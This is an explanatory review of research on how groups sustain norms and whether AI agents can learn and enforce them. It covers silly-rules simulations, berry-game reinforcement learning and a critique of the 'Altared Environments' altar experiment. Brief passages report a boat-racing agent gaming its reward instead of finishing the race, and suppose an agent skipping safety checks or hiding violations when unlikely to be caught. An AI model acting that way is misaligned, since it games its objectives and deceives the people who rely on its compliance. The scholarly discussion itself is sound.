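# Altared Environments: does a visible rule-giving institution help AI agents learn and enforce norms?

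## How groups sustain norms, and what the "silly rules" experiments found

Rakshit Trivedi, Nikhil Chandak, Carter Blair and colleagues presented the paper *Altared Environments* in July 2024 at the Agentic Markets workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained self-interested artificial agents in a berry-growing game and asked whether an "altar", a visible spot that displays the group's rule, helps the agents learn to follow the rule and punish agents that break it. The question comes from a theory of law that co-author Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed a decade earlier with the political scientist Barry Weingast, and from later simulations of rules that look pointless.

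### Why punishment comes before compliance

Through most of human history, ordinary members enforced their group's rules by criticising offenders, mocking them, refusing to trade with them or shutting them out. These are sanctions, or penalties that one agent imposes on another for its behaviour. Often the offence had not harmed the punisher, who acted on the group's shared view of what is punishable. This is called third-party punishment. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) uses a model to show that such punishment can support a legal order without police or government.

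The model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. Now and then the seller can save money by skimping on one buyer's order, and the buyers can respond only by not buying for one period. The arithmetic here follows the draft of the article, Hadfield and Weingast (2011). Suppose a good sells for 30 and costs 17 to deliver properly, and the seller cares about next period's profit as much as this period's. Cheating one buyer saves 17. If only that buyer stops buying next period, the seller loses a profit of 13 and still comes out ahead. If both stop, the seller loses 26, and cheating no longer pays. In general, for a price P, a delivery cost c and a discount factor δ (the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's), a joint boycott deters cheating but a lone one does not when c lies between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

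So the buyer who got a proper delivery has to join in punishing the seller, which requires her to know that a wrong has occurred. But each buyer has a private sense of what counts as a wrong. A change of packaging may be a breach to a buyer whose warehouse depends on the usual packaging, but trivial to the other buyer. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can work out that private judgement, so nobody can coordinate on it. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a classification institution, which publicly classifies every delivery as wrongful or not, so that all parties know the answer and know that the others know it. The institution has no power to punish anyone. Their examples include the English common law, a merchants' guild and the elders of a village.

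A buyer who joins a boycott gives up a purchase she would have liked to make, so she needs a reason to take part. Hadfield and Weingast argue that punishing sends a signal. If a buyer doesn't join a boycott, she reveals that she no longer thinks this set of classifications serves her. The other buyer then gives up on joint punishment, and the seller starts to cheat both of them. Joining is worthwhile only if the institution's verdicts match the buyer's own often enough. From this condition, Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that people associate with law: general rules, stability, impersonal reasoning, and a process open to members' complaints. They prove that such an order can sustain itself, but leave aside how a group comes to accept one institution over another. The learning mechanisms by which people adapt to a new society's rules about punishment are also unknown, according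 to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026).

In this model, punishment is enough to explain obedience. Once members reliably punish the same acts, anyone who looks after her own interests will avoid those acts, whether or not she cares about the rule. The difficulty is getting members to punish the same acts. If half a village punishes people for planting red berries and the other half punishes them for planting green, a newcomer is punished whatever she plants and can't learn which to avoid. When a shared classification coordinates punishment, and members mostly avoid the acts it marks as punishable, the group has what Hadfield and Weingast call a normative social order. *Altared Environments* uses "normative infrastructure" for what sustains such an order: the shared classifications, the institutions that supply them and the practice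 of enforcing them.

### Rules that keep members informed

Many of the rules that groups enforce protect nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it does not, as with most dress codes. Their main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, but on nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke both the shafts and the feathers, and they use only dark feathers. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long with bright feathers; the others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. These rules carry religious meaning for the Awá, and "silly" means only that they have no direct material effect. Because silly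 rules are arbitrary, they later proved useful for testing language models, which cannot have learned them in training; *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules give group members information. Someone deciding whether to stay in a group needs to know whether the others will defend her if someone wrongs her, and she would rather know before it happens. Silly rules give her more chances to see whether the others enforce rules.

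The simulated groups have 100 members and a fixed list of rules that everyone knows. Members meet in random pairs, and at each meeting an outsider may break a rule. One member is the victim and the other is a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always act against violations and lose a small amount at every meeting to signal that they are punishers. The rest never punish. The outsider backs off if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Ignoring the loss from signaling, members therefore gain on average from staying only if more than half of the group are punishers. A member who decides that staying isn't worthwhile can leave permanently and receive a payoff of zero.

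Silly meetings are added to the important ones, so if nine rules in ten are silly, a member has ten meetings in the time she would otherwise have one. When advertising uses no resources, the extra meetings can only help her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as the share of silly rules approaches 100%, the extra benefit of knowing the true share of punishers from the start falls to zero, because she can learn it by watching before much is at stake. With 99% silly rules, ten meetings include on average only 0.1 important ones.

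When advertising lowers a member's payoff, the effect of silly rules depends on how sure members already are of the share of punishers. In the first set of simulations, 60% of members were punishers, and everyone began as confident of this as if they had already watched 50 bystanders. Silly rules only did harm here. When advertising took 0.02 from a punisher's payoff at each meeting, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. With 60% punishers, a member gains 0.1 on average from each important meeting, but a punisher who sits through nine silly meetings for each important one loses 0.2 to advertising.

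Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made members less confident in their estimate of the share of punishers. The actual share and the estimate both stayed at 60%, but the estimate now carried the weight of only two observations. One bystander who fails to punish lowers such an estimate to 40%, below the level at which membership is worthwhile, so a few unlucky meetings can cause a group to collapse. When advertising was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules still existed after 250 time steps (one step is the time it takes for one important meeting), with an average of 50 members. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before their size stabilized. In a final variation, the actual share of punishers dropped to 40%, so members were better off leaving. Groups with a high proportion of silly rules then dissolved within a few steps, while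 the others lasted longer.

Silly rules help a group only when enforcement takes little effort and members are unsure whether others will enforce the rules. The result also rests on large assumptions, since the simulated members know every rule from the start and the punishers are programmed to punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an AI system that cannot tell silly rules from important ones will cut back on both alike when it cannot follow them all. They also asked, but did not answer, whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would deprive people of the information those rules provide.

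### Learning to punish from scratch

The next experiments dropped the assumption that agents already know how to punish. They use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Each agent is a small neural network that receives an observation, picks an action and collects points. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more points more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train at once in a shared world, each for its own points, so what works for one agent changes as the others learn.

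The usual mathematical description is a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state and every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward each agent receives. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the present state. If agents see only part of the state, the game is partially observable. In their summary for DeepMind, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) contrast this with ordinary game theory, where the modeller has to specify in advance the rewards for every combination of choices, and a choice such as "cooperate" is a single move. In a learning simulation, an agent has to practise punishing others, which involves turning, chasing and aiming.

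Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported two versions of the experiment, one in a 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, and one in a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Both use the same game. Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, move around a small grid for 1,000 steps and eat berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for food. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, each berry it eats is worth 1 point instead of 4.

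The delay makes this very hard to learn. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries, and it has no signal showing which one poisoned it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Agents also discount the future, and at the rate Köster and colleagues used, a loss 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A taboo can close that gap. In the conditions with rules, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a change of colour that other agents can see but it cannot. Any agent can "zap" another with a beam, which takes 35 points from the target. In the preprint, an agent that zaps a marked violator gains a net 15 points and removes the mark, while one that zaps anybody else loses 20. The group as a whole therefore loses 20 points when a zap hits a violator and 55 when it hits an innocent agent, so a taboo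 has to prevent many poisonings before the group benefits.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rule and no mark. The second had what they call the important rule, a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. The third kept that rule and added a silly one, under which eating a certain harmless berry brought the same mark and punishment.

Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, and after the early learning the group earned more than it did without rules, even counting the reward lost to zapping. Surprisingly, the groups with the silly rule earned the most for a stretch of training. In the PNAS version, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten time bins and found a significant advantage over the important rule alone in the fourth, fifth and sixth (t(28) = 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43). The fourth and fifth remain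 significant after correction for ten comparisons. They give no percentage, but with 15 populations in each condition, the t-values imply large differences of roughly 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations between populations. The preprint reports the same test values but places the benefit one bin earlier, in the third to fifth. In both versions the benefit is confined to the middle of training, and the preprint suggests that the reward continually lost to enforcing a useless rule may cancel it later.

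Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to practice. Agents first learned to stop zapping unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they got better at catching marked ones, and the number of successful punishments rose. Only after that did they begin to avoid the taboo berries, and punishments fell again. A second taboo berry creates more violators early on, which gives agents more chances to learn to punish. That skill carries over from one rule to another because a marked agent looks the same and earns its punisher the same reward whichever berry it ate. Agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately, but they learn faster in a group that punishes violators quickly and reliably. Late in training, the agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with one.

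Some of the evidence for this account is stronger than the rest. In the PNAS version, among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). Among populations with the silly rule, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), although they punished much more and were poisoned much less overall. Köster and colleagues also tested trained agents one at a time in an empty room with one object. Agents from the silly-rule condition avoided the poisonous berry more and went after a marked player faster than agents trained with only the important rule. This is stronger evidence because the behavior of other agents during the test cannot explain the difference.

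In further tests reported in the preprint, Köster and colleagues varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the length of the delay. They expected the silly rule to help more in bigger groups and when the poison was harder to identify. The benefit changed with all three variables but did not rise steadily with any of them. It was greatest with eight players, the setting in which they had first found it, so its size probably depends a good deal on the details of this game.

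Children seem to learn in the opposite order, with early enforcement building on early compliance. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, they come to like what they see often because it is familiar, and they are unfriendly to people who depart from it. Köster's agents have no such liking for the familiar and punish because they are rewarded for it. Köster and colleagues write that they have not shown that punishment would evolve, since they supplied a "hefty reward" for it themselves. They also write that they have not shown that training value is why human societies have silly rules.

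The classification of berries also came from the experimenters, who fixed in advance which ones were taboo, and the game engine applied the marks and gave out the rewards. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them, but their game has no lawspeaker. Agents have nowhere to look up what is forbidden. They can only learn that zapping a discoloured neighbour earns a reward and that eating certain berries tends to get them zapped. *Altared Environments* describes this as a "hidden" classification institution, which is accurate for the rule but less so for the violations, since the mark shows every onlooker whom to punish, even if the onlooker doesn't know the rule. Trivedi and colleagues kept the rewards for correct punishment but displayed the rule at a spot on the map that agents can visit.

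## Should norms be built into AI systems or read from the group?

In the berry games, the experimenters decided what was taboo. A company that releases an AI agent to order stock or answer customers can't do that, because the people the agent deals with already have rules. Most developers try to teach a model its norms before release. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) instead want agents that can work out a group's norms on arrival and help enforce them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, some of whom worked on the berry games, agree that norms belong to groups but have a different explanation of how anyone learns them.

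### The case for building norms in

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two standard training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers likely to score well. In constitutional AI, the developer writes down principles, and training pushes the model towards answers that fit them. Some researchers also collect values from many groups of people, an approach they call pluralistic alignment, and others want to train agents to follow the law.

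According to the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and make it harder for users to talk a model into bad behaviour, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise tries to train good judgement, explaining its reasons to the model.

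An agent with settled values can also refuse to go along with the people around it. If a sales team routinely lies to customers, an agent that takes its norms from the team will learn to lie, while one that had already learned honesty has a reason not to.

Language models also start with considerable social knowledge. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall that safety researchers asked in 2016 how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. This looked hard because the designer would have needed to write such distinctions into the robot's reward. A language model already encodes the fact that a phone probably belongs to somebody, and its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

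Building norms into AI systems requires choosing whose norms to use. Reasonable people disagree deeply about norms, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats this disagreement as a gap in the justification for any one choice and connects that gap to calls for democratic control. OpenAI's 2023 project on "democratic inputs" was one attempt to let the public help choose.

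### Why nobody can write the full list

Hadfield's side of the debate starts from contract law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function, which gives an AI system a value for every action in every situation, to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, thinking each one through takes time and money, and a court can't enforce terms about things it can't observe. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects, have limited time, and can't teach some of the things they want with current methods. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

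Better rewards for the measurable part of a job can make overall performance worse. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where strong rewards for speed may reduce courtesy to other drivers because courtesy is much harder to reward.

Human contracts work even when they are incomplete because the community fills the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she reads an implied term into it because she expects to pay for any damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

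Whether breaking the vase matters depends on the setting. It doesn't matter if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call loading a community's norms into a machine "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract". They would instead teach the machine to predict what the community will punish.

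Norms also change after training ends. At Hadfield's talk *Alignment is social* (2025), a listener said that people carry a picture of their society's norms, which developers could surely extract through human feedback. Hadfield agreed but said the picture goes out of date, as it did with mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, so an agent has to keep watching for changes. Polls don't solve this because, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), they are too slow for decisions made at AI speed, and past preferences are weak grounds for choices in new situations. *Reading the Room* adds that the usual training methods fit a model to individuals, or to sums of individuals, and so miss how a group behaves as a group.

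Hadfield's last complaint is about legitimacy, because it seems undemocratic to Hadfield for researchers to decide which values are good and put them into everyone's systems. Hadfield also objected in the talk that any constitution behind Claude was secret. That objection doesn't fit the document Anthropic has published, but the company chose its contents, so the complaint about legitimacy still applies.

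The argument that built-in norms will always be incomplete is strong against a list of rules but weaker against trained judgement. Anthropic gives much the same reason for preferring judgement to rules. It is still disputed whether judgement that a developer trained last year can replace observing the community today. Hadfield and Koh treat gaps as inevitable, but they treat the response to them as a design choice, which includes deciding when an agent should stop and ask a person.

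### Competence and compliance, defined

The 2026 essay turns this into a research agenda. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that democracy depends on ordinary decisions, such as paying what a court has ordered or avoiding firms that break the law, and that AI agents will soon make many of them. "Matrix" in their title has the old Latin meaning of "womb", the surroundings in which something grows.

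Their definitions begin with a group of agents in a Markov game. A classification scheme, C: S × A → {0, 1}, labels each action in each state as permissible or impermissible. A sanctioning scheme, σᵢ: S × A → Δ(Aᵢ), gives the probability of each response agent i might make to a violation it observes. A joint policy, π*, describes how all the agents behave, including how they punish. If no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the group is in a sanctioning equilibrium.

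A newcomer doesn't know which equilibrium the group is in. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell group the unknowns as θ = (C, σ, π*) and give the newcomer beliefs about θ, which it revises as it sees how people react. Its reward combines material payoffs with the sanctions it can expect. Such a problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent has to act well while still learning what environment it is in. Information is therefore useful to the agent. If it isn't sure whether late payment is acceptable, for example, it may gain by asking first.

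An agent is normatively competent to within ε if its expected payoff, across a range of possible groups, is at most ε below that of an agent that knew θ from the start. If the informed agent would average 100 and the newcomer averages 97, the shortfall is 3. Some shortfall may be unavoidable, since when the only way to discover a rule is to break it, every newcomer is penalized at least once. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell expect the shortfall in human societies to be small, because groups are alike in having dense sets of rules and institutions that outsiders can read. This is a hypothesis, and the definition doesn't depend on it.

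A separate measure of compliance, sanction regret, counts how many more punishable actions an agent takes than it would under the equilibrium policy, with later actions weighted less. An action counts even if no one punishes it.

### An institution that agents can consult

Even a competent agent will struggle where the norms are unclear. The essay's main example is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer on price, quality and reliability. There may be thousands of suppliers, too many for a person to supervise every choice. Then the awkward cases arrive:

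- A local politician urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election.
- A supplier that won a small-claims judgment against the retailer wants its money before it delivers the next order.
- A supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group or, in another version, a political party.
- A supplier with a record of late deliveries offers to pay money into the AI agent's own crypto wallet.

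Communities will disagree about some of these. One may want the retailer to drop the supplier over the racist emails, while another may think a salesperson's opinions are irrelevant to business.

The certificate authorities that vouch for websites could also vouch for an agent's behaviour, and ratings like those on shopping platforms could record it, but neither would establish what the norms are. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose Model Specification Institutions to do that. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries with democratically selected members would write a specification of acceptable behaviour and keep it up to date. The institution would also publish worked examples, supply reward models for training, and run a service that agents can query during a task.

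A retailers' trade association might set up such an institution and commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure. An agent could infer from this general commitment that it shouldn't drop the politician's opponent as a supplier. If the politician accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent might also need to know whether a court had ruled on the accusation and whether the labour rules were themselves in dispute. It could send a query to the institution, which would put it to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide, regularly checking its predictions against real jury decisions. Retailers could choose not to join. Where the law leaves no choice, a state could run the institution, for example to confirm that a court order is valid.

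Developers already train models with written specifications, examples and reward models. The proposal changes who writes the specification and lets agents consult the current version after release. The institution would give real agents a single public answer about what is punishable, as the altar does in *Altared Environments*. It has no prototype yet, and the essay doesn't estimate how often a jury would have to sit.

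### Norms as patterns that people complete

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, do without rewards. They model a person as someone with a language model in the head, who acts by predicting what somebody of their kind would do in the circumstances, without comparing payoffs. For example, Alice is hungry, sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she likes apples. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana.

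In this theory, a convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. If enough of the precedents in someone's memory change, the behaviour changes too. A sanction is any word or action that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when it is encouraged by a conventional pattern of sanctioning, which holds even among strangers.

Sanctions work here mainly as information. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, you don't hurt the prime minister, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, by contrast, a boycott works because it takes away the seller's profit. Leibo and colleagues object that such models depend on payoffs that the modeller has to invent, and that small changes to those numbers can overturn the result. The berry games are open to this objection, since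 their agents learned to punish in return for a reward that the experimenters set.

Leibo and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that their theory is simpler because it uses one mechanism, whereas rational-choice theories need both a drive to maximise and a set of preferences. But they replace a few invented numbers with a network trained on a whole culture's writing, and they treat rational calculation as another learned pattern, so it is hard to think of behaviour that would contradict their theory. They describe their claim that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms as a conjecture.

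### Where the positions part

A robot that runs on a language model would probably have learned in advance to walk around the vase, so that example is less useful now. The versions with the sacred vase and the urgent equipment are more useful, because the right action depends on facts about the people present. Leibo and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2024 paper. They think models understand common sense well, but they oppose a single standard for every use, since a comedy writer's assistant may swear and a kindergarten teacher's may not. They would prefer many AI systems that communities of users can adapt.

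The 2026 theory suggests that built-in norms may be difficult to adapt. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules and recall when needed, from implicit norms, which are built into the network through repetition. When the two conflict, behaviour usually follows the implicit norm. They compare this with the finding that retraining a model changes its behaviour more reliably than instructing it does. This supports building values in, because users will find it harder to talk a model out of what it learned in training. But it also makes it harder for an agent to adapt to a community whose norms differ from those in its training data. For example, a model trained only on texts from 1950 would reflect that year's views on women and authority.

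A second disagreement is over whether a group needs an explicit institution to establish norms. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept that small foraging bands manage without one, by talking things over until they settle on a pattern. But they argue that as a group grows and its members become less alike, they disagree more often about what is punishable and need an identifiable body to decide. Members' signals to one another are also hard to read. *Reading the Room* notes that people often punish with silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which shows the offender which rule was broken. Leibo and colleagues hold that precedent and sanctioning are enough to produce a norm, and that legislatures and courts matter mostly for changing explicit rules and settling conflicts. The altar experiment tests whether a visible institution helps AI agents learn and enforce norms.

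Whether AI agents should punish is the most contentious point. Training a model to be honest or law-abiding governs only its own conduct. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want agents to refuse business with firms that flout the law. They base this on the two-buyer model, in which a seller profits from cheating one buyer unless both stop buying. If one buyer is replaced by an AI agent that always buys from the cheapest seller, cheating becomes profitable again. In the 2025 talk, Hadfield left open whether agents should boycott a company that discriminates in hiring. The 2026 essay favours punishment but rules out pressure on business partners over party politics.

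Leibo and colleagues' theory is a reason for caution. If every sanction also teaches onlookers what is normal, many agents with the same training could shift a norm that no community had decided to change. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to switch a whole group to a new convention.

### Cheating and bad rules

An agent that cares only about avoiding punishment will cheat when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose it saves 2 points by skipping a safety check, others notice one skipped check in twenty, and it loses 10 points each time they notice. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, so the agent gains 1.5 points on average per skipped check. By the definition above, this agent is highly competent, more so than an honest one.

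This is why Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell measure compliance separately. Each skipped check adds to the agent's sanction regret, whether or not anyone notices. In a true sanctioning equilibrium, no member could profit from cheating. The danger comes from AI agents that can do things the group's enforcers never anticipated, such as hiding violations better than any person could.

But a measure doesn't motivate an agent to follow the group's norms. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had suggested giving the agent an internal penalty, like guilt, whenever it predicts that the community would judge its action wrongful. They took the idea from Adam Smith, who described a moral person as someone who sees their own conduct through the eyes of an impartial spectator. Developers would have to train that penalty into the agent before release. So the agenda also needs at least one built-in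 value, respect for the group's judgement, and faces the familiar difficulty of checking whether training has instilled it.

Punishment can also keep bad rules in place. *Reading the Room* repeats a result from evolutionary theory that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Leibo and colleagues give slavery as an example of a practice people once considered appropriate, and cite research showing that thankless tasks at work fall mostly on women, who are asked to do them and agree more often. An agent that reads norms perfectly would learn such norms too, and one that enforces norms would help sustain them.

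Hadfield acknowledges that terrible value systems exist, but calls them a human problem that engineers have no authority to solve by choosing better values. She argues instead for democratic control, in which community members must be able to complain to the institution and change its classifications, as democracies did when they required businesses to serve customers of all races. Higher institutions can also limit lower ones. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children.

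This answer works best where the highest institution is democratic and sound. In a segregated town under a segregationist government, a competent and compliant agent would enforce segregation. A fixed prohibition from the developer would prevent this, but it would also let a company overrule the community.

A listener at Hadfield's talk worried that if AI agents carried out an institution's decisions, the institution could drift away from what people want and still function. Institutions have always needed people to do this work, and people can refuse or revolt. Hadfield replied that aligning agents with human institutions doesn't mean giving the agents votes or seats on juries. That keeps people in charge of making the rules, but the listener was asking about who carries them out. The essay counts ordinary citizens' refusal to go along with unlawful decrees as an important defence of democracy.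 To preserve that defence, an agent would have to recognise when an institution has overstepped its authority, without relying on that institution to tell it.

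## The altar experiment: does displaying the rule help?

The altar in *Altared Environments* is a square of nine tiles in the middle of the map, with a picture of a red berry that represents the rule that everyone should plant red berries. The name refers to the idea that humans developed sacred places as authoritative sources of rules. Trivedi and colleagues predicted that agents with an altar would coordinate sooner, and lose less in the process, than agents that have to discover the same rule from their rewards.

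### A field that grows best in one colour

"Altared Environments" adapts the game Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. An agent can eat ripe berries or replant a site in any colour. Eight agents earn 2 points for eating a red berry, and the other eight earn 2 for a green one. Berries of any other colour earn an agent 1 point, so no agent prefers blue. Planting earns nothing.

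Berries ripen at a rate proportional to the share of the most common colour. That share is one third in an evenly split field and 1 in a single-colour field, so the single-colour field ripens three times as fast. In an earlier version of the game, described in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the field has 384 sites, and at each step an empty site produces a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour. If agents eat the berries promptly, an evenly split field yields about 123 berries in 1,000 steps and an all-red field about 369.

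If everyone eats the same amount, a berry is worth 1.5 points on average in an all-red or all-green field, and 1 point in an all-blue field. The group therefore does equally well with red or green, as long as all the agents choose the same one. Agents that prefer green would rather have a green field, but even they do better in a red field than in a mixed one, because three berries worth 1 point each are worth more than one berry worth 2.

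Agents can fail to produce a field of mostly one colour in two ways. They can plant over one another's berries in different colours, or they can leave the planting to others and just eat. An agent's own colour makes both behaviours visible. It takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and after eating it may turn grey until it plants again. In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, the chance of turning grey after a meal is 1 minus the share of the most common colour. They added this because agents in a nearly uniform field had been recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders.

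### Paying agents to punish

Any agent can punish another by zapping it. The target always loses 10 points, which is as much as it earns from five to ten berries. Trivedi and colleagues compared three conditions that differ in what the punisher gains or loses and in whether the map has an altar.

| Condition | Altar | Punisher's points for zapping a red agent | Punisher's points for zapping any other agent |
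|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | No | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | No | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Yes | −10 | +10 |

With either form of the rule, an agent loses 10 points every time it zaps, then gains 20 if the zap hits a violator. Grey agents count as violators. In the altar condition, each agent also has a memory slot that starts empty. When the agent steps on the altar, the picture goes into the slot and is part of the agent's observations from then on.

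If a fraction p of the agents are violators, an agent that zaps without looking at the target's colour gains 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, points on average. This is positive only if p is above one half. If the agent could have eaten a berry instead, the threshold rises to 0.55 or 0.6, depending on the berry. Early in training, when agents act more or less at random, red, green, blue and grey might be equally common. Three agents in four would then be violators, and a random zap would gain 5 points on average, so agents can gain points from punishing before they learn the rule. Once three agents in four are red, a random zap loses 5 points on average, so as compliance spreads, agents have to check the target's colour or stop zapping.

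Trivedi and colleagues trained each agent's network separately with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. Episodes lasted 2,000 steps, and each training batch held 32,000 steps. The networks consisted of fully connected layers, which respond only to the current observation, so the slot was an agent's only way to carry information from one step to the next.

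Trivedi and colleagues expected agents to learn in three phases. Agents would first connect the picture on the altar with the points they gained and lost by zapping, then punish the right agents, and finally plant red themselves to avoid punishment.

### What the agents did

The altar agents earned the most and stayed ahead of the hidden-rule agents throughout training. Under free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. Whether the rule was displayed or hidden, trained agents had turned more than 95% of the field red by the middle of an episode. The field was redder in the altar condition in all four snapshots taken during training. By the last snapshot, at iteration 400, most altar agents had stopped free-riding and planting other colours, while several hidden-rule agents still did one or the other.

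In both rule conditions, agents learned to stop zapping red agents. Correct zaps kept rising in the altar condition, while agents in the hidden-rule condition mostly stopped punishing. Trivedi and colleagues consider this the more interesting result, because agents may forget to plant once the field is red, and others have to keep punishing them for it. They counted zaps at empty ground separately because agents fired them often and they didn't affect anyone's points.

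If both fields are more than 95% red by mid-episode, their ripening rates at that stage differ by about 5% at most. So the altar agents probably gained more of their lead in points earlier in each episode, when the field was still mixed and they had more planters at work. Trivedi and colleagues don't break down the rewards in a way that would confirm this.

The rising number of correct zaps is also hard to interpret. In Köster and colleagues' berry game, punishments rose while agents learned to enforce the taboo and fell once they obeyed it. In the altar condition, correct punishments kept rising even though most agents obeyed, which requires a steady supply of violators. Agents with grey marks may have provided that supply. When 95% of a field with 384 sites is red, only about 19 sites are left to replant, so an agent that turns grey may have trouble becoming red again. Zapping it earns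 10 points, more than any berry does. A count of zaps can't distinguish whether the altar agents were keeping free-riders in line or had found an easy source of points.

### Reasons for doubt

*Altared Environments* doesn't mention repeated runs or error bars in its text or captions. This matters because groups trained the same way in this game can behave very differently. Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups and found wide variation, including one group that returned to complete free-riding late in training. If Trivedi and colleagues trained one group per condition, the gap between altar and hidden rule could be luck. The workshop's *Call for papers and talks* (2024) asked for only four pages of main text, which may explain some missing detail, but it set no limit on appendices.

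Training was also short. If each iteration used one batch, iteration 400 came after 12.8 million steps, compared with about 500 million for Vinitsky and colleagues. The hidden-rule agents might have caught up with more training. The altar would then have sped up learning without changing what the agents eventually learned, which would still be useful but is a smaller claim.

A more basic problem is that the altar showed red in every episode, and the rewards always favoured red. An agent could learn from its points alone that zapping red agents loses points and zapping anyone else gains them, so the altar added no information. Since the memory slot could only be empty or show red, it recorded only whether the agent had been to the altar yet.

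Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the altar helped agents connect the content of the norm with correct punishment. But an agent that has only seen a red altar has had no chance to learn that the altar's colour matters. If someone changed the altar to green, nothing in the agent's training would give it a reason to stop zapping green agents. *Altared Environments* also leaves the first of the three phases untested, because it does not report how often agents visited the altar or compare the accuracy of agents with a full slot and agents with an empty one. Trivedi and colleagues could have made that comparison with the runs they already had.

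The experiment also didn't test an institution under the conditions where it should be most useful, because the rule and the sixteen agents stayed the same. According to *Normative Modules* (2024), which applies the idea to language-model agents, groups with a single authoritative institution can keep cooperating when their environment or membership changes.

If the altar did help, the rule it displays may not be the reason. A landmark in the middle of the map might bring agents together, which would give them more practice at punishing. An extra input can also change how a network learns, whatever the input means.

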